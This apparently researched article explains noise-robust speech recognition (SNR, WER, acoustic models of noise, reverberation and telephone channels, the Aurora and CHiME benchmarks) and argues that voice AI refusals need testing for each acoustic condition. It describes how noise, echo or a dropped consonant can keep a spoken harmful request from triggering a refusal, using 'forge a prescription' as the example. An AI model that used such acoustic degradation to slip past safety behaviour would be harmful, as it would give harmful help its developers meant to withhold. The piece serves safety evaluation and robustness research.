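# What noise-robust speech recognition teaches about safety training for voice AI

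## Spoken requests, refusals and acoustic conditions

Noise-robust speech recognition aims to transcribe speech correctly from bad recordings, such as those made in a kitchen with the tap running, on a speakerphone in a bare meeting room, or over a weak mobile connection. *An Overview of Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Li, Deng and colleagues, already covered 30 years of techniques. Safety training, which is much newer, is the stage at which the developer of a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to respond to text) teaches the model to decline requests for harmful help.

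OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features such as Voice and Dictation, some of them on their commute. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced the same voice model for outside developers, with telephone support. Much of the speech that reaches such models therefore comes from cars, streets and phone lines. An acoustic condition is the combination of background noise, room and channel that affects speech before it reaches a system, where "channel" means everything between the air and the model that alters the sound. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did badly in other acoustic conditions. Refusals might also do badly there, or they might not, and the arguments for each depend on how a voice system works internally.

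### One request, two designs

Take a five-word request that an assistant should decline: "Help me forge a prescription."

The microphone delivers a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure. At 16,000 numbers per second, a common rate for speech, a two-second request contains 32,000 numbers. Many systems then cut the waveform into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 200 slices for this request. They compute the energy in each frequency band of each slice, and these energies are the spectral features. The encoder, a neural network trained on many hours of speech, then turns the slices into vectors (lists of numbers) that carry the words and, to a varying degree, the voice and tone. The encoder of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, produces 50 vectors per second, or about 100 for this request. The two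 main designs can be identical up to this point.

In a cascade, the recogniser transcribes the speech and passes only the text to a language model, which reads "help me forge a prescription" exactly as if someone had typed it. A third model then speaks the reply. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. *AuRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways of adding audio input to language models, gives the usual assessment that this design is practical because it reuses mature parts, but that the transcript is a bottleneck. A developer can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the language model responds, which is one reason OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still offers the design as an option. But if the recogniser writes "help me for a prescription", the language model receives a clumsy and harmless sentence, and no later stage can recover the missing word. *Evaluation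 of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that the transcript omits tone, accent and emotion, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure began in the acoustics or in the language model.

A speech language model takes speech as direct input, with no transcript in between (many papers say "large audio language model"). Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe three components: an acoustic encoder, a projector and the language model itself. The projector has to solve a mismatch of length and format. The encoder has produced about 100 vectors, while the typed request would occupy perhaps six or seven tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a language model handles text. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) sorts most solutions into three groups:

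- Convolutional downsampling merges neighbouring vectors at a fixed ratio.
- CTC compression uses a rough guess at the character spoken in each frame to drop blanks and merge repeats.
- A Q-former holds a small set of learned queries, each of which collects a summary from the whole sequence. It generally did best in the comparisons that the survey cites.

The projector outputs soft tokens, vectors with the same format as the vectors for words but tied to no particular word. The system places them beside the written prompt, and the language model answers. (Some models instead convert speech into a fixed set of sound units and add those units to the language model's vocabulary.) According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), designers often freeze the encoder and the language model and, in effect, train only the adapter between them. A frozen language model keeps whatever it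 learned about declining typed requests, but whether a spoken request triggers that behavior presumably depends on how closely the soft tokens resemble the typed words.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the result. Ultravox behaved almost like its cascade. On sorting news stories by topic, the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive. A speech language model may therefore amount to a cascade with a hidden transcript, or may not, depending on the model. Billa tested classification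 and question answering, not refusals, so it would be a guess to say that refusals follow the same pattern.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It passes harder questions to a separate model such as GPT-5.5, so a refusal can come from either model.

### Degraded sound and two ways to measure it

Noise, reverberation and the channel all change speech before a voice AI receives it. Noise is other sound added to the speech, such as a fan, traffic or people at the next table. Reverberation is the speech's own reflections from walls and furniture, which arrive late and smear each syllable into the next. Speaking louder helps against noise but not reverberation, because the echoes get louder too. The channel is the equipment and connection that carry the speech. A cheap microphone dulls some frequencies, a telephone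 line cuts off the high ones, a codec (the software that compresses sound for transmission) discards detail, and a bad connection loses whole fragments.

The standard measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 15 dB it has about 32 times the power, and at 10 dB ten times. At 0 dB they are equal, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. Billa mixed the babble of many talkers into spoken test questions at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. Without added noise, Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old Google model, was two percentage points more accurate than the strongest cascade at judging film reviews. At 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy had dropped from 90.4% to 80.2% and the cascade's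 by only 2.6 points, which left Gemini 5.6 points behind, a reversal that could not have been predicted from the clean scores.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't measure echo or channel effects, and a single intelligible background voice can cause different errors than a steady hum at the same SNR.

The second measure concerns the output. Word error rate, or WER, counts the words that a recogniser got wrong and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

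WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose the speaker says "help me forge a prescription" and the recogniser writes "so help me for prescription". It has inserted "so", substituted "for" for "forge", and deleted "a". That makes three errors over five words, a WER of 60%. (Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%.)

Suppose the recogniser makes only one error in the five-word request. Dropping "a" and turning "forge" into "for" both give a WER of 20%, but only the second removes the harmful part. WER weighs every word equally, while the decision to refuse often depends on one or two. Billa found something similar with film reviews, where 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its cascade involved a damaged transcript. Losing a "not" can make a bad review read as a good one. A low WER therefore gives only limited assurance about refusals.

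### How developers train refusals

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, and it continues a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in roughly two steps. In supervised training, they show the model example requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and the developer tunes the model toward the preferred kind. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to make its reasoning models think at length before they answer, and says this helps them follow its safety policies.

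Three rates describe the result:

- The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.
- Harmful compliance means giving the harmful help that the user asked for.
- Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, for instance one for help with renewing a prescription.

Refusal and harmful compliance rates do not add up to 100%, and in speech a large share of responses can be neither. For example, a model might mishear "forge a prescription" as "for a prescription" and suggest seeing a doctor. Over-refusal matters just as much for noisy speech, since a model that refused every request over a bad line would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

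It has also become less clear what counts as a refusal. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved from plain refusals to what it calls safe completions, where the model is meant to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone planning a holiday display or building explosives. A good answer may not include an explicit refusal, so a test that searches for apologetic phrases will miscount refusals.

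Safety training examples are mostly text, as far as published accounts show. Developers already had large collections of typed harmful requests, and recording people reading them aloud is slow. Developers can also generate speech with a text-to-speech system, but this synthetic speech is usually clean and carefully articulated. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and risks, reported that refusals learned in text carried over to voice. The model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe answers, and over-refusal was practically unchanged. The audio in that comparison was synthetic, so the result is good evidence only about clear speech.

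### The question in two halves

Aloufi and colleagues define safety in these models as the ability to identify and mitigate harmful spoken requests "independent of acoustic realization". Most people would probably accept that goal; the dispute is over how to achieve it and whether anyone would notice if a model fell short.

The first half of the question is whether a model must be trained on safety examples in many acoustic conditions, or whether it can learn refusals from text and clean speech and rely on the encoder to handle noise. The second half is whether developers must test refusals separately in each acoustic condition, or whether one overall score is enough.

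Both halves arose from an observation in the same 2024 system card, where OpenAI mentioned anecdotal evidence, without numbers, that background noise, echoes and low-quality audio made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less robust. Speech recognition researchers had worked on this kind of failure for decades and had found a remedy in multi-condition training, which means training one model on speech from many acoustic conditions.

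There is a decent case that refusals need no such remedy. If the encoder maps a noisy request and a clean one to nearly the same vectors, the language model receives nearly the same input either way, and only the encoder needs to be made robust to noise. But an encoder can also preserve the words well enough for an answer while shifting the vectors away from the region where the model learned to refuse. The model would then understand the request and comply with it. Which of these happens has to be tested, and the result may differ between models.

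One reason to report a separate score for each acoustic condition is that an average can hide a poor result. If a model declines 98% of harmful requests from quiet rooms and 70% of those from moving cars, and nine in ten test clips come from quiet rooms, its overall refusal rate is still 95.2%. Separate scores are also the only way to find out whether safety training on noisy audio is necessary.

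Most current tests do not report results by acoustic condition. Aloufi and colleagues rendered 1,400 unsafe prompts in a single neutral voice so that differences in the results would reflect content alone. Their separate fairness test varies the speaker's accent, gender and emotion, but not the acoustics of the room. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) comes closer to real use by scoring answers to recordings from consenting users as well as to synthetic speech. The two sets of scores can differ. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored higher than its predecessor with synthetic prompts (0.91 versus 0.72) but lower with real ones (0.82 versus 0.88). The drop was not statistically significant, and the prompts differed in content as well as in sound, so acoustics may have had no effect. OpenAI's testers did try altered audio, but the published scores are broken down by type of harm and not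 by acoustic condition, so they cannot show whether acoustics mattered.

OpenAI already advises developers in its guide to begin testing with synthetic speech and then replay human recordings to see how microphones and acoustic conditions affect an agent's behaviour. Its checklist for GPT-Live covers completed tasks, conversational timing, speech recognition in background noise and dropped connections, but not refusals.

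## How noise, rooms and channels alter speech

A developer who wants to replay requests in different acoustic conditions first needs to know what each condition does to the sound. Li and colleagues build their overview on the standard description:

y[m] = x[m] * h[m] + n[m]

The index m counts the samples of the waveform, x is the clean speech, n is the added noise, and y is the signal that reaches the system. The impulse response, h, is what would arrive if the speaker produced a single click. This would be the click and its echoes in a room, or a slightly blurred click through a cheap microphone. The star means convolution, which treats speech as a series of clicks of different sizes, replaces each one with a copy of h scaled to that size, and adds the overlapping copies.

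### What noise does to one frequency band

Recognisers usually work from band energies, so the equation is most useful when written for one frequency band in one short slice of audio, or frame. Deriving this form takes four steps, and the first and third are approximations.

1. A Fourier transform splits the frame into frequencies. If h is much shorter than the frame, the convolution becomes an ordinary multiplication at each frequency: Y = XH + N.
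2. Squaring gives the power: |Y|² = |X|²|H|² + |N|² + 2|X||H||N| cos β. The angle β describes whether the speech and noise waves are in step and reinforce each other, or out of step and partly cancel.
3. Researchers usually drop the last term, because it averages out to zero when speech and noise are unrelated. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, warn that it can still be large in any one frame, mainly where speech and noise are about equally strong.
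4. The system adds up the power within each band and takes the natural logarithm.

With x, h, n and y now standing for log energies in one band, the result is:

y = x + h + ln(1 + exp(n − x − h))

The channel adds a constant, h. The noise adds the last term, which depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in that band. In decibels, the noise raises the reading by 10 × log₁₀(1 + 10^(−SNR/10)), which is about 0.04 dB at an SNR of 20 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB, and 10.4 dB at −10 dB. At −10 dB, the speech is 10 dB weaker than the noise, so the reading is only 0.4 dB above the noise level and depends very little on what the speaker said.

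*A Hybrid Approach for Speech Enhancement Using MoG Model and Neural Network* (2015) uses a cruder version, in which each band holds only the louder of the speech and the noise. This shortcut is off by at most 3 dB if one ignores the dropped term.

### Why quiet consonants vanish before vowels

A shift of 0.04 dB is harmless for a loud vowel, but the SNR of a recording is an average over the whole utterance, and vowels supply most of the power. In *The Power of Fundamental Speech Sounds*, Sacia and Beck (1926) measured individual sounds in the conversation of 16 speakers and found a range of nearly 2,000 to 1 between the strongest and the weakest. The table uses their averages and adds noise 20 dB below the vowel of "talk".

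| Sound | Relative power | SNR | Upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| vowel in "talk" | 1,870 | 20 dB | 0.04 dB |
| s in "sit" | 38 | 3.1 dB | 1.7 dB |
| j in "jot" | 19 | 0.1 dB | 3.0 dB |
| t in "tap" | 6 | −4.9 dB | 6.1 dB |
| f in "for" | 3 | −7.9 dB | 8.6 dB |
| v in "vat" | 1 | −12.7 dB | 12.9 dB |

"Forge" has roughly the vowel of "talk" and ends in the j sound of "jot". At this noise level, the noise barely affects the vowel, but the j that separates "forge" from "for" is no stronger than the noise. The f is even weaker, but a listener or a language model can often guess it from the rest of the sentence. The j is harder to guess, because without it "help me forge a prescription" becomes "help me for a prescription", which is also made of common words.

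The averages in the bottom rows are rough because most f and v sounds were too weak for the equipment to measure, and each average includes only one measurable observation. But a later example shows the same pattern. *Understanding Decibels* reproduces a passage by the phonetician Peter Ladefoged on a recording of "We saw three dogs", in which the vowels were about 34 to 44 dB above the room noise, the s about 17 dB and the th about 13 dB. If the room noise rose by 20 dB, the vowels would still be about 14 to 24 dB above it, but both consonants would be below it.

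The table also treats each sound as if it had a single frequency band, which makes some consonants seem easier to mask than they are. Turner (1993), in *Distribution of sound levels for consonants and vowels within individual frequency bands*, found that consonants were in many cases more intense than vowels in the higher bands. Many everyday noises are strongest at low frequencies, so an s can remain audible in its own high band even when the overall SNR is very low. Sibilants (s, sh and similar hissing sounds) resist noise best, according to earlier work cited in *Discrimination of consonants in quiet and in noise in Mandarin-speaking children*. Plosives such as p, t and k resist it poorly because they consist of a closure and then a short burst, and *Rational speech comprehension* notes that background noise easily hides the burst.

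Human listeners show the same pattern. In *Speech Recognition in Natural Background Noise*, Meyer, Dentel and Meunier (2013) played single French words to 36 people over noise from an open field, at SNRs from −8.8 to −18.4 dB. The listeners recognised 91.5% of the vowels and 70.3% of the consonants, and 98.7% of the deletions involved a consonant. They still understood some words at −18 dB, probably in large part because most of the noise lay below 300 Hz and left the higher bands fairly clear.

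### Why a model fitted to clean speech makes errors

Suppose a recogniser has learned from clean recordings that, in a certain band, one sound averages 30 dB and another 40 dB. If noise at 40 dB is added, the quieter sound rises to 40.4 dB, almost the level the recogniser learned for the louder one, and the louder sound rises to 43 dB. A recogniser that relied on this band would confuse the two sounds, even though the speaker did nothing different.

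The noise has shifted the sounds, and a model could learn their new positions from noisy examples. But it has also shrunk the gap between them from 10 dB to 2.6 dB, and training cannot restore that difference to the signal. The model has to compensate by using other frequency bands, neighbouring sounds or the meaning of the sentence.

Noise also changes the shape of the distribution of speech features. Li and colleagues simulated clean speech in one frequency band with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, then added noise at increasing levels. Once the noise averaged 20 or more, the quieter half of the distribution piled up at the noise level, making the distribution lopsided. Older recognisers described each sound with bell curves, which fit lopsided distributions poorly.

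This helps explain a large rise in errors under mild noise. Droppo and Acero report that a spoken-digit recogniser trained only on clean speech got about 0.4% of words wrong on clean recordings and 5.4% wrong at 20 dB, or 14 times as many. A uniform shift of 0.04 dB is unlikely to have caused that. The extra errors presumably come from the quiet sounds and the pauses, whose levels change by many decibels even when the vowels barely change. Current encoders are trained on far more varied recordings, so less speech falls outside the range they have learned. How such shifts propagate through a speech language model is a separate question.

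### Rooms

The band equation assumes that h is much shorter than a frame. This is reasonable for a microphone but not for a room, which is why Li and colleagues leave reverberation out of their overview. A room's reverberation time is how long sound takes to fall by 60 dB. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.3 to 0.7 seconds for a typical living room, compared with frames of 25 to 128 milliseconds.

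Take a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds. The level falls by 100 dB per second, so only 2.5 dB in a 25-millisecond frame, which leaves 56% of the energy. Each frame therefore contains the tails of many earlier ones, and the single multiplication in step 1 has to become a sum:

Y(t) ≈ H(0)X(t) + H(1)X(t−1) + H(2)X(t−2) + … + N(t)

Here t is the frame number, and H(1) describes how much of the previous frame is still sounding in the current one. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, the sum needs about 60 terms to cover the echoes until they drop by 60 dB.

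In "forge", the final consonant is about 20 dB weaker than the vowel before it. If the person speaking is far enough from the microphone for echoes to make up most of the sound, the vowel's echoes take about 200 milliseconds to fade by that much, and by then the consonant may be over. When the person is closer, the direct sound is much stronger than the echoes, so the echoes start at a lower level relative to the vowel. A phone held to the mouth and a smart speaker on a kitchen shelf can so produce very different recordings in the same room.

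Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that reflections arriving within about 50 milliseconds help both people and recognisers, and make speech more intelligible than the direct sound alone. Later reflections do harm. Spectrograms (plots of energy by time and frequency) in *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) show them smearing the formants, the resonance bands that distinguish one vowel from another.

Reverberation still makes recent recognisers less accurate, though larger ones seem to lose less accuracy. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) compared Whisper models on 1,600 clean samples and 1,600 reverberant ones. Reverberation raised every model's word error rate (WER), by 15.5 percentage points for the smallest, Whisper-tiny, and by 2.3 points for Whisper-large-v3. Even the best WER on clean samples was 29%, which is strangely high for Whisper, so the exact sizes of these gaps may be unreliable.

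### Telephones, codecs, clipping and lost packets

A channel that only makes some frequencies louder or softer fits the equation well, since it adds a constant to each band. A traditional telephone line removes nearly everything outside roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. In the missing bands, h is so negative that x + h falls below n. There, y is just the noise on the line, and amplifying those bands afterwards raises only that noise.

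*The Perception of Speech and Its Relation to Telephony* (Fletcher and Galt, 1950) compiles years of tests in which listeners identified the sounds in spoken syllables. They identified 98.1% of sounds correctly over the full system, 97.3% with everything above 4,400 Hz removed, and 94% with everything above 2,885 Hz removed. At 94% per sound, listeners would get all three sounds in a three-sound syllable right about 83% of the time.

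Fletcher and Galt also describe a rule of thumb that error rates multiply when bands are combined. If listeners miss 10% of sounds with one band alone and 20% with another, they miss about 2% with both. Speech thus has a lot of redundancy across frequencies, and a telephone line removes some of it. A caller in a quiet room may lose little, but traffic noise covers some of the remaining bands.

Narrow bandwidth, as on phone calls, obscures some of the sounds that are easiest to recognize in noise. In *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes*, 15 hearing-aid users identified consonants in noise with full and with narrow bandwidth. The largest difference was for s, which they identified correctly in 78 more of 120 trials with full bandwidth. Good results in street noise are therefore weak evidence of good results on phone calls.

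The other channel distortions don't fit the equation at all, because their effect depends on the speech itself or on chance:

- Codecs discard detail, and the resulting error changes from moment to moment with the speech. Codecs designed around a single voice can also turn background noise into odd warbling sounds.
- Clipping happens when a sound is too strong for the equipment, which cuts off the peaks of the wave and so creates frequencies that the speaker never produced. It affects loud sounds and spares quiet ones, the reverse of noise. Sacia and Beck described an amplifier that audibly distorted the vowel of "tap", the sound with the highest peaks, even when it seemed no louder than its neighbours.
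- Packet loss typically removes about 20 milliseconds of an internet call at a time, and the receiving software fills the gap by repeating or extending what came before. This works fairly well in the middle of a long vowel. It cannot restore a t whose burst was in the missing packet.

Software can also remove speech before the model receives it. Many voice systems have a detector that passes on only the audio it classifies as speech, and quiet talkers may fall below its threshold. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of live dictation, reports that a version of Whisper behind such a detector had a WER of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispered speech. Nearly all the errors were missing words, because the detector had dropped the audio. A detector could drop the harmful part of a spoken request in the same way, even in a room with no noise.

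### Why the remedies differ

A fixed channel adds the same constant to every frame, so a system can remove it by subtracting each band's average over the utterance, unless the channel has pushed the band below the noise. For steady noise, the system has to estimate the noise level and correct each sound differently, because noise shifts quiet sounds more than loud ones. Late reverberation has no steady level to estimate, but it consists of the speaker's own earlier words, so a system can partly predict it from the preceding frames. *Recent Advances in Distant Speech Recognition* (Delcroix and Watanabe, 2016) therefore treats removing it as a separate stage from noise reduction. When a television is talking in the background, both signals are speech, and the system has to work out which one to follow.

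A method that corrects one of these distortions can fail on another. Droppo and Acero report that subtracting the average works across different telephones and microphones but breaks down as the reverberation time approaches the length of a frame. A living room with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds exceeds the frame length by a factor of 24.

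## How speech recognition measured robustness

A method that removes the effect of a cheap microphone can fail in an echoing room, so a single overall error rate gives little idea of where a recogniser will work. Speech researchers therefore built condition grids. They take one set of recordings, make a copy for each acoustic condition, and report a separate word error rate (WER) for each copy. A simple grid has a column for each type of noise and a row for each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the speakers and sentences stay the same, any difference between two cells comes from the acoustics.

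Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, describes how to fill a noisy cell. The researcher picks a random stretch of noise as long as the utterance and measures the power of both after a filter that imitates a telephone line, which keeps rumble below the telephone band from counting. The researcher then multiplies the noise by a factor g and adds it to the speech:

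g = √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

If speech and noise start out equally strong and the target is 10 dB, g is about 0.32.

### Aurora-2: digits and unseen noise

One of the best-known grids, Aurora-2, came from the telephone industry. Around 2000, a working group at the European standards body ETSI wanted phones to compute the spectral features of speech and send those, instead of the sound, to a recogniser on a server. Pearce (2000), in *Enabling New Speech Driven Services for Mobile Devices*, explains that the group was looking for features that would halve the errors in noise. The group fixed the recordings and the recogniser's configuration so that any change in the score came from the features.

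Aurora-2's recordings are strings of spoken digits with noise added at signal-to-noise ratios from 20 down to −5 dB. NII's *IPSJ SIG-SLP Speech Recognition Evaluation Environment* documents a Japanese copy of the design with seven noise levels: clean, 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB. Aurora-2's baseline, trained only on clean speech, was the digit recogniser whose errors multiplied under mild noise.

Aurora-2 has three test sets:

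- Set A uses the same noises as the noisy training data.
- Set B uses noises from other sources.
- Set C takes some noises from A and B and passes the sound through a different filter, to imitate a changed channel.

A test set is a matched condition if its acoustic condition was present in training, and a mismatched condition otherwise. For a recogniser trained on the noisy data, set A is matched and sets B and C are mismatched.

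A matched score shows what a recogniser can achieve when its developers have the right data. If that score is poor, collecting more of the same noise probably won't help much. But a good matched score doesn't show whether the recogniser can cope with noise in general or only with the noises in its training data. Only a mismatched score can show that, and the difference matters a great deal in practice because most users' kitchens and cars are not in anyone's training data. Pearce reports average accuracy of 68.8% after clean training and 85.6% after training on many conditions, but much of the second figure comes from matched tests.

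A small gap between matched and mismatched scores can overstate how well a recogniser generalises, because the unseen noise may resemble the training noise. In *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, Droppo and Acero started from a recogniser trained on the noisy data, which had a WER of 7.16% on the matched set A and 7.38% on the mismatched set B. They point out that the noises in set B have long-term spectra similar to those in training.

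They then added a learned correction to the features and tuned it over repeated passes through the training data. The largest version cut errors on set A by 11%, to a WER of 6.37%. On set B the best WER was 7.21%, and after about four passes most versions did worse than the recogniser had done with no correction. The average over all three sets was still better than at the start, because the gains on familiar noise outweighed the small losses on unfamiliar noise. A developer who watched only the average could easily have missed the losses on unfamiliar noise.

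### Aurora-4: read news and combined conditions

Aurora-4 replaced the digits with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Hirsch's design has 14 test sets, based on the same utterances by eight speakers. One set is clean, and six each add one type of noise: car, babble, restaurant, street, airport or train station. The other seven repeat the same seven conditions with recordings of the same readings from a second microphone. For some speakers this was a telephone handset, which limited the speech to telephone bandwidth.

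Aurora-4's noisy training data and its tests use the same six noises, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 20 dB in training and 5 to 15 dB in the tests, so about half of the test range overlaps with training. Half of the training utterances also came from a variety of second microphones. A good Aurora-4 score after such training is therefore weak evidence about performance in unseen noise. The benchmark is much better for showing what happens when two distortions occur together.

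The table combines the 14 sets into four groups and covers two recognisers trained on the noisy data. One is an early baseline from *Aurora Evaluations*, by ISIP, a laboratory at Mississippi State University. The other is the baseline neural network that Rownicka, Bell and Renals (2019) compared with their own designs in *Multi-Scale Octave Convolutions for Robust Speech Recognition*.

| WER on Aurora-4 | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average of 14 sets |
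|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIP baseline | 23.5% | 31.3% | 49.3% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Rownicka and colleagues' baseline | 2.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |

For the 2019 network, noise alone added 2.5 percentage points to the WER and the other microphone alone added 2.0. With both, the WER was 14.5%, rather than the 6.7% expected if the two effects simply added up. For the older recogniser, noise made no further difference on average once the microphone had changed. Neither result could be predicted from the first three columns, so a grid needs cells for combinations, such as a noisy street heard over a phone line.

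The last column depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the recognisers. There are six sets with noise and six with both distortions, so the average is

(clean + 6 × noise + other microphone + 6 × both) / 14

If the four groups counted equally, the 2019 network's average would be 6.4% instead of 8.7%. Neither average would reflect the results for a user who mostly talks in a quiet room.

The separate scores also changed how researchers judged remedies. Rigazio, Nguyen and colleagues (2003), in *Large vocabulary noise robustness on Aurora4*, tried a range of techniques over 52 conditions and found it difficult to design one that was best in all of them. They got their best average, 30.8%, by combining several. Parihar and Picone's *Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluations* lists results for two competing front ends (the software that computes the features). The better one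 cut the average WER from 62.2% to 37.2% when the recogniser had trained on clean speech, but only from 39.8% to 31.5% when it had trained on noisy speech. The gain in percentage points was about three times as large in the mismatched test, so a claim that a method reduces errors in noise means little without a description of the training data.

### Living rooms and distant microphones

In 2010, Aurora-2 was still in use, but some researchers thought it had become a poor guide to robustness. In *The CHiME corpus*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues object that a recogniser can largely solve the digit task by recognising vowels. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, but most of the other digits have their own. Since vowels are easier to hear in noise than most consonants, a recogniser could score well on noisy digits and still be unable to tell "forge" from "for".

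Their other objection is that Aurora-2 adds the same noise at every SNR, which creates conditions that wouldn't occur in real life, such as a busy cafeteria at 20 dB.

The CHiME researchers instead recorded about 40 hours of background sound in a family's living room and kitchen, using a dummy head with microphones in its ears. The recordings include a washing machine, a television, two children and some gerbils. They also measured room impulse responses, which let them add the room's echoes to clean recordings of short commands so that the commands sounded as if spoken two metres from the dummy. To get a low SNR, they placed the command at a loud moment in the background recording without changing the volume.

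This made the levels natural, but two rows of the grid then differ in more than level. Vincent, Barker and colleagues (2013) note in *The Second CHiME Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* that each SNR tends to come with different kinds of noise. The mixtures also leave out the speaker's reaction to noise. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that people in a noisy room raise their voices or wait for a quieter moment.

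The first CHiME challenge, in 2011, scored only the letter and the digit in each command. Since B, D, G, P and T all share a vowel, recognisers had to identify the consonant to tell them apart. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2017), in *The CHiME challenges*, report that human listeners got 98% of these words right at 9 dB and 90% at −6 dB. A basic recogniser trained on echoing but noise-free speech got 82% and 30%. Since people still got 90% right at −6 dB, most of the information was still in the signal, so the recogniser was at fault. The best of the 13 entries reached 96% and 86%.

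The second challenge, in 2013, tested two changes in separate tracks. In one, the simulated speaker moved slightly, which made little difference. A combination of four entries averaged 94.1% there, close to the 94.7% that people had scored on the first challenge. In the other, teams had to transcribe *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Even the best entry had a WER of 14.8% at 9 dB and 44.1% at −6 dB, so the nearly human results on six-word commands did not carry over to ordinary sentences. Vincent and colleagues called their own tasks "still highly artificial".

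The REVERB challenge of 2014 focused on echo. As Delcroix and Watanabe describe it, the speaker was 0.5 to 2 metres from the microphones, in rooms with reverberation times of about 0.25 to 0.7 seconds. The noise was steady and weak, at an SNR of around 20 dB, so most of the difficulty came from the echo. The test included simulated and real recordings. A baseline recogniser got 48.9% of words wrong, while a strong system with several microphones got 9.0% wrong.

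### CHiME-3: real recordings against simulated ones

Mixing noise into clean speech is cheap and gives exact control, but it was unclear whether the resulting scores predicted performance in real use. The third CHiME challenge tested this by recording 12 people as they read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones, usually from about 40 cm away, on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2015, *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*). Four speakers supplied the recordings for training, four for tuning and four for the final test.

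Each person also read sentences in a quiet booth. For the simulated test, the organisers removed the speech from the real recordings as well as they could, then mixed the booth readings into the remaining background at the original signal-to-noise ratio. The test set had 1,320 real utterances and 1,320 simulated ones.

Twenty-six teams took part. The baseline, a neural network trained on both real and simulated noisy speech, had a WER of 33.4% on the real test data. The best entry reached 5.8% and the runner-up 9.1%.

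| WER by environment | Baseline, simulated test | Baseline, real test | Best entry, real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 20.6% | 51.8% | 7.4% |
| Café | 23.8% | 34.7% | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian area | 21.7% | 27.2% | 6.2% |
| Street junction | 19.9% | 20.1% | 5.2% |
| Average | 21.5% | 33.4% | 5.8% |

The simulation was almost exactly right for the street junction but badly wrong for the bus. This surprised the organisers, because bus noise is often steady and should be fairly easy to handle. They suggest that vibration made it hard to hold the tablet still, and that people spoke more quietly to avoid disturbing other passengers. Speech recorded in a booth includes neither effect, even at the right SNR.

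Simulated scores were also unreliable for ranking systems. Scores on the simulated and real tests correlated strongly across all entries, but one system had a WER of 6.9% on simulated speech and 23.1% on real speech. It ranked 22nd on the real test but would have ranked sixth on the simulated one. Among the many systems with simulated scores between 6% and 10%, there was no significant correlation. The teams knew that the real test would decide the ranking and presumably tuned for it, so the correlation might have been different if they had tuned for the simulated test. In their 2017 overview, Barker and colleagues still advise "extreme caution" with challenges that use only simulated speech. However, all the best systems benefited from simulated *training* data.

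Real recordings also have problems. The speech and the noise aren't available separately, so the SNR is an estimate. For the same challenge, the 2015 paper gives an average of about 5 dB, while the 2017 overview gives a range of −5 to 0 dB. Recording real people is also slow, so there were few speakers. The baseline made nearly twice as many errors on the final test as on the tuning recordings, apparently because three of the four speakers in the final test were hard to recognise. All four read in every environment, so the comparison between environments was still fair.

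The challenge was also a limited test of generalisation, because the training and test recordings came from the same tablet and the same four kinds of place. Barker and colleagues say that this seriously understates the mismatch a real product faces. CHiME-4 made the task somewhat harder by limiting some tracks to one or two microphones. Some of the organisers later studied the effect of leaving an environment out of the training data.

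### Meetings, leaderboards and current error rates

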